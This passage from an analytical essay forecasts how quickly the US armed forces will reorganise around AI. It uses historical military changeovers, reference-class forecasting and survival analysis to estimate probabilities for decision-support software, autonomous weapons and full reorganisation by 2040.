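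The main cautionary example in *The Case for Caution* is the US Army's nuclear reorganisation of the 1950s, known as the Pentomic Army. The Army replaced the regiments in each division with five battle groups, spread out to survive atomic attack. The groups proved too small for prolonged fighting, nuclear weapons proved politically unusable, and the Army lost nearly a decade. Plummer treats the cancelled Future Combat Systems vehicles as a repeat of the mistake.

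In all these cases forces moved too early, but they also move too late, as they did with the cavalry. Plummer would reorganise only once AI is reliable, mature and decisive in combat. Armed forces can seldom prove that in peacetime, as the long argument over the cavalry showed.

Jensen and colleagues want new formations soon, whereas Plummer wants to wait, but both call for many more field experiments. The US Navy of the 1920s prepared for carrier aviation without committing fully to it. It ran trials on one small carrier and gave aviators a path to promotion. Plummer's advice includes no such path for the specialists who run the experiments.

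Electrification also shows why this is a false choice. Navies added searchlights, radio, director firing and radar to existing ships, and none reorganised its fleet around the searchlight. Together, over several decades, these additions changed how fleets found and fought each other.

### Matching the cases to the kinds of AI

No single past case fits all of military AI, so the table pairs each kind of AI with the closest one and shows where the comparison is weak.

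| Kind of military AI | Closest past case | Why it fits | Where it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tools | Telephones and other civilian electrical goods | Forces copy civilian practice, and no unit loses its role | Chatbots make mistakes that are hard to spot |
| Decision-support systems | Naval radio and director firing | Crews keep their weapons, but authority moves | Commercial suppliers are further ahead, and updates come faster |
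| Autonomous weapons added to a force | Submarines before 1914 | New specialists work alongside the old branches | Small drones are far cheaper and depend on civilian parts |
| Autonomous weapons that replace crewed platforms | Horse cavalry and battleships | A branch stands to lose its work and standing | AI may take over a crew's tasks one at a time |
| AI across a whole force | Electrification | Gains depend on many other changes | One case, with an uncertain end date |

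The Marine Corps' tanks don't fit neatly into any of these rows because no new machine replaced them. But they are the best guide to how fast a service can remove a platform once its chief has decided and nobody with a veto objects. Horowitz argues in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that AI's many civilian uses will limit the advantage of moving first, but that effective military use may demand a degree of organisational change that established forces find hard.

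A system can also move from one row to another. The uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly beside the F-35 are an addition. If they became good enough to fly the mission alone, which could happen without any visible change to the aircraft, fighter squadrons would have to compete with them for money and people. The history of the cavalry would then be a better guide than that of the submarine.

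## Turning past delays into a forecast for AI

Matching each kind of military AI to a past case gives a starting point for a forecast, but not yet a date or a probability. The usual next step is reference-class forecasting, which predicts how long something will take from how long similar things have taken. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated it with a project he had worked on, a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team's members guessed it would take between 18 and 30 months. When one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared, the expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team carried on and took eight years.

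Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a working method for transport projects. The method was needed because rail projects had cost on average 45 per cent more than forecast and attracted about half the expected passengers. The forecaster picks past cases that are numerous enough for statistics and similar enough to compare, works out the spread of their results, and places the new case within it. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg warns that suitable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and this is the main difficulty in applying the method to AI.

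A forecast about military AI needs two extra steps at the start, because people disagree about what counts as adopting AI and when it began:

1. Define the event.
2. Choose the date from which to count.
3. Choose the past cases.
4. Estimate how long such cases take, including the ones still running.
5. Adjust for what is different this time, above all the chance of a major war.

### The event and the starting date

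It is hard to judge whether a branch has been "reorganised around AI". A more usable criterion is that, by the end of 2040, most front-line units in at least one American combat branch rely mainly on AI systems, with crewed platforms in a supporting role. An outsider could check most of this against published lists of units and equipment.

Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can decide its answer. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone to identify* (2021), forecasters judged whether this would happen within a year. The drone had to fit the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon and have acted autonomously during the attack itself, and someone with authority had to confirm it. An administrator later voided the question.

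The starting date for lethal autonomous weapons is uncertain. In March 2021 the United Nations reported what may have been the first use of a lethal autonomous drone, a Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, but it is unclear whether a person was controlling it. A 20-year delay would end in 2040 if that was the first use, and in the late 2040s or later if the first use is still to come. The starting date for decision-support software is clearer, since Project Maven began in 2017.

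### The delays so far

The table lists the intervals from the case histories and the budget records. For the two Air Force aircraft, the retirement interval starts when the service first formally asked to retire them, because Congress had to agree. For the three older cases, the interval in the last column ends at the changeover, when the successor had taken over the main job.

| Case | First use to changeover | Decision to last retirement | Decision to working replacement |
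|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, horses to armour | 23 years | 22 months (last mounted unit in battle) | 18 months |
| British army, horses to armour | 22½ years | About 5 years | 2½ years |
| US Navy, battleships to carriers | 22 years | 49 years, or 15 if ships in reserve count as abandoned | 6 months |
| US Marine Corps tanks | No single successor | 14 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Global Hawk Block 30 | No single successor | About 10 years | No dated replacement |
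| A-10 | No agreed successor | Still running after nearly 13 years | None yet |

The first column looks remarkably consistent, while the second runs from 14 months to half a century. Neither impression is quite reliable.

### Counting the cases still running

The A-10 is a censored case because the Air Force is still flying it. Leaving it out of the forecast would drop the slowest of the recent cases, and treating its retirement as complete today would understate the delay.

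Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It lets each case count for as long as it is under observation. Each time a case ends, the estimate falls:

new share = old share × (1 − cases ending now ÷ cases still running just before)

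The three recent American retirements show how it works.

| Years since the decision or request | Still in service just before | What happens | Share still in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | The Marine tanks go | 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 |
| 10 | 2 | The Block 30 goes | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 13 (now) | 1 | The A-10 is still flying | 1/3 |

The median is 10 years, the point at which the share drops to half or below. Leaving out the A-10, an unfinished case, would nearly halve the estimate, because the midpoint of the two finished cases is less than six years.

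Adding the cavalry and battleship cases brings the median back down to about five years, because both armies got rid of their horses fairly quickly once they had decided to. The median therefore depends as much on which cases are included as on how unfinished ones are treated.

The method also assumes that cases drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to how long their delays would have lasted. That assumption would fail if a forecaster stopped counting whenever a service withdrew its request to retire a weapon. The Air Force stopped asking to retire the A-10 for several years because its own studies favoured keeping the aircraft, so the withdrawal was a sign of a long delay. The figures above count from the first request and keep counting through any withdrawal.

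### Few cases, famous cases and one pair of wars

A median from three cases, or even six, deserves little weight. Clark and colleagues note that the estimate is often very uncertain towards the end of the curve, even in medical studies, and theirs followed hundreds of patients.

The bias towards famous cases also matters, because a few quiet retirements would change the result. If three more services had each removed a platform within two years of deciding to, the median for the larger group would fall from five years to two. Such retirements exist, including most of those the Air Force requested for 2022.

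A vivid story can outweigh statistics even when people see both. *The outside view*, a textbook chapter on forecasting, describes an experiment in which people considered a medical treatment that worked 30 per cent of the time. Of those who also read about a patient for whom it failed, 7 per cent chose it, compared with 78 per cent of those who read about a patient for whom it worked. The story of the stubborn cavalry general probably has a similar effect on how readers think about military AI.

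The 22 or 23 years in the table's first column are also weaker evidence than they look, because the cases are not independent. All three changes began during or soon after the First World War and ended just before or during the Second, so they are close to a single observation. The Royal Navy's copper sheathing comes from a different century, but it took about 20 years from the first trial to a mostly coppered fleet, and it too ended in a war. The interval may mostly reflect the time until the next big war.

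For the two American cases, 22 or 23 years is therefore better treated as a minimum for peacetime. Most American cavalry regiments still had their horses in 1938, and without the war the change would presumably have taken longer, though nobody can say how much longer.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2000, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, forecast how far 29 military technologies would advance by 2020, rating each as moderate, high or revolutionary. He is unusual in having later checked his own predictions, and in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018) he changed ten of the ratings. Of the eight technologies he had rated "high", seven turned out moderate and one, robotics, revolutionary. He had been right about computer hardware and software, the only two he had called revolutionary.

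A forecaster who rated all 29 technologies "moderate" would have matched 24 of the revised ratings, while O'Hanlon matched 19. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the uniform forecast would have missed computers and robotics, which mattered most. It also relies on loose categories and on O'Hanlon's grading of his own forecasts. Still, it suggests that a forecast of modest change in any particular military technology is hard to improve on, and that the exceptions matter more than the average.

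O'Hanlon's explanation of his errors is more useful for forecasting AI than the score. He found it hardest to foresee how technologies would combine and how armed forces would respond to them, and a forecast of AI adoption has to predict both. He also concluded that drones, despite their progress, had generally not replaced earlier systems.

O'Hanlon (2018) then repeated the exercise for the next two decades in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*. He expected AI to join computers and robotics as a fast-moving field and thought that robot swarms might mature. He concluded that the changes "may or may not add up to a revolution", which no outcome could contradict. In Defense News (2021), he still thought change would probably be faster than in the previous twenty years, but he was wary of expecting change on the scale seen in the Second World War.

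The more specific predictions are easier to check:

- O'Hanlon wrote that rail guns might soon replace traditional guns on some large ships. The Navy cancelled its rail gun in 2021, though the planned battleships are supposed to carry one.
- He thought swarms might mature by 2040. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance for drones called the state of swarming "overstated", according to Steckler.
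- He quoted General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking American officer, who said in 2016 that the country might be about a decade from being able to build a robot that decides whom to kill. That decade has just ended. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably within reach for large uncrewed aircraft, so Selva may have been roughly right, but he was predicting an ability and said there were no plans to use it.

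In *Predicting Military Innovation*, a study for RAND, which does research for the US government, Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999) instead tried to help intelligence analysts judge which armed forces were likely to change. They looked for serious external threats, ambitions to overturn the existing order, scarce resources, a cohesive society, senior officers who champion new ideas and career paths open to reformers. They left out military culture because they doubted it could predict much.

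Ukraine today meets most of the indicators on their list, and the American cavalry of the early 1930s met very few, so the indicators seem sensible. But they are meant to show which forces will change, not when. They are also based on three successes, the Israeli armed forces, the North Vietnamese army and the Chaco War of the 1930s between Bolivia and Paraguay. Without failures to compare, nobody can tell how many forces had the same advantages and did not change. Isaacson and colleagues acknowledged that three cases were too few to test the framework.

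Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated when a member of the G20 group of large economies will first field lethal weapons that need no human control. In November 2025 their median answer was May 2031. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to July 2037, and about 7 per cent of it lay beyond 2050. Only 17 people had taken part. A single country fielding a single weapon would be enough to count, so the changeover from older weapons would come later.

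An older question on the same site suggests some caution about crowd forecasts. *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to* (Anthony, 2018) asked how many would promise within a few months to stay out of lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six, and two did.

### Why military forecasts run optimistic

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article, collects cases in which American officials promised more than a technology delivered. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said engineers had solved all the major problems of a system to shoot down nuclear missiles. The United States eventually opened one site, in 1975, and closed it within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on the rail gun, then cancelled it because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power.

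The article gives several reasons why such promises keep coming:

- Planners imagine the best case and ignore overruns on similar projects, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.
- People ask "Can I believe this?" of evidence they like and "Must I believe this?" of evidence they don't.
- American officers learn a "can-do" attitude that makes doubt look like disloyalty. RAND found that managers of the cancelled Future Combat Systems felt they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.
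- A manager whose programme competes for money gains little by being frank about its problems.

Flyvbjerg similarly distinguishes people who fool themselves from people who mislead others on purpose. The difference matters for reform, but an outsider who hears only the promise usually can't tell which kind of person made it.

According to the same article, people also underestimate technology in the long run. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS, partly because the services had not formally established that they needed it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms in the 1991 Gulf War. Today nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft depends on GPS. This pattern of expecting too much early and too little later is known as Amara's Law, after the futurist Roy Amara.

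The article uses examples selected to illustrate excessive optimism, so they can't show how common it is. It also treats AI as a partly different case, because engineers can revise software far more cheaply than a gun barrel. But that helps only if someone notices the software's mistakes. The article describes one target-recognition program that was right only about 25 per cent of the time when the camera angle and the number of missiles changed, yet reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers.

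This evidence is a reason to discount dates that come from plans and sales pitches, such as the Marine Corps' expectation that AI will transform its ground forces between 2036 and 2040. It doesn't justify lengthening the historical delays, because those are based on what forces did and already include the disappointments.

### Adding the chance of a major war

War needs its own adjustment, because nearly all the fast changeovers in the record happened in or just before one. The simplest way is to forecast the two futures separately and combine them. Take a 20 per cent chance of a major war by 2040, an 80 per cent chance of the event if the war comes, and a 30 per cent chance if it does not:

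0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40

The total is 40 per cent. All three inputs are illustrative round numbers. Changing one at a time shows which matters most.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Total forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major war | 20% | 5–40% | 33–50% |
| Chance of the event if war comes | 80% | 60–95% | 36–43% |
| Chance of the event without war | 30% | 10–60% | 24–64% |

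The peacetime figure matters most because peace is more likely than war, but the historical cases provide the least evidence about peacetime. A forecaster would learn more from watching what the services do in an ordinary budget year than from the public argument about military AI, much of which concerns what a war with China would do.

The chance of a major war is a guess. Steckler describes what a total war would change but does not estimate how likely one is, and O'Hanlon expected nuclear weapons to keep deterring the largest wars. A major war means a long one against an opponent of similar strength, so the 2026 war with Iran does not count.

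Even such a war might not bring change, because it could start as late as 2039 or end within weeks. Training also takes time. In May 2023 Ukraine's allies agreed to send it F-16 fighters, which other air forces had flown for decades. The first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently. In the cross-country data, a war in a weapon's first decade was associated with adoption only about two and a half years sooner.

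Peacetime change can be slow even when no weapon or branch is at stake. Steckler points out that the US Army began designing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on the final version in June 2025.

### Estimates for three kinds of military AI

The estimates below use the same formula and 20 per cent chance of war, but with inputs closer to the historical evidence. They are judgements, and the ranges are wide because reasonable people could choose quite different inputs.

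| Kind of AI | Event in the US armed forces by the end of 2040 | Without major war | With major war | Combined | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-support software | Most operational headquarters have cut or merged staff sections because software does their work | 60% | 85% | 65% | 40–85% |
| Autonomous weapons | Most front-line units in one combat branch rely mainly on them, with crewed platforms in support | 10% | 40% | 16% | 5–35% |
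| Full reorganisation | Most units, careers and basic manuals assume AI at the centre | 3% | 15% | 5% | 1–20% |

Naval radio is the best guide to decision-support software. The British and American navies each took about 15 years to build radio into their fleets. A delay of the same length starting in 2017 would end in 2032, eight years before 2040. The experts in Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030* (2025) expected the biggest gains to come from logistics, intelligence and decision-making.

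The estimate is not higher because the event requires headquarters to give up staff, and so far Maven has mainly replaced other software. Some commanders also see a limit to what they will hand over to AI. In May 2026 the head of the Army's special operations forces told senators that AI is "not a replacement for human decision-making". If the event only required most headquarters to use such software every day, the chance would be well above 90 per cent.

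For autonomous weapons, adding 22 years to the Metaculus median for a first fielding gives 2053, and adding them to the disputed use in Libya gives 2042. The peacetime figure is low because both dates fall after 2040. The law is unlikely to be the obstacle, since in October 2025 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave only a 5 per cent chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning such weapons before 2031.

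The change could come faster mainly because a force could first reorganise around piloted drones, as Ukraine has begun to do, and then let software choose the targets. The second step would not require closing any units and might take only a software update. An observer who waits for autonomous weapons to displace tanks or fighters could therefore miss the more important change, the earlier move from crewed vehicles to piloted drones.

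The forecast for full reorganisation has the weakest evidence, because electrification is the only close comparison. It suggests a date between the 2050s and the 2080s. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, where operations already run at machine speed, so cyber units may reorganise well before the rest. The upper end of the range, 20 per cent, allows for the chance that AI will do much of the reorganising itself, which electricity could not.
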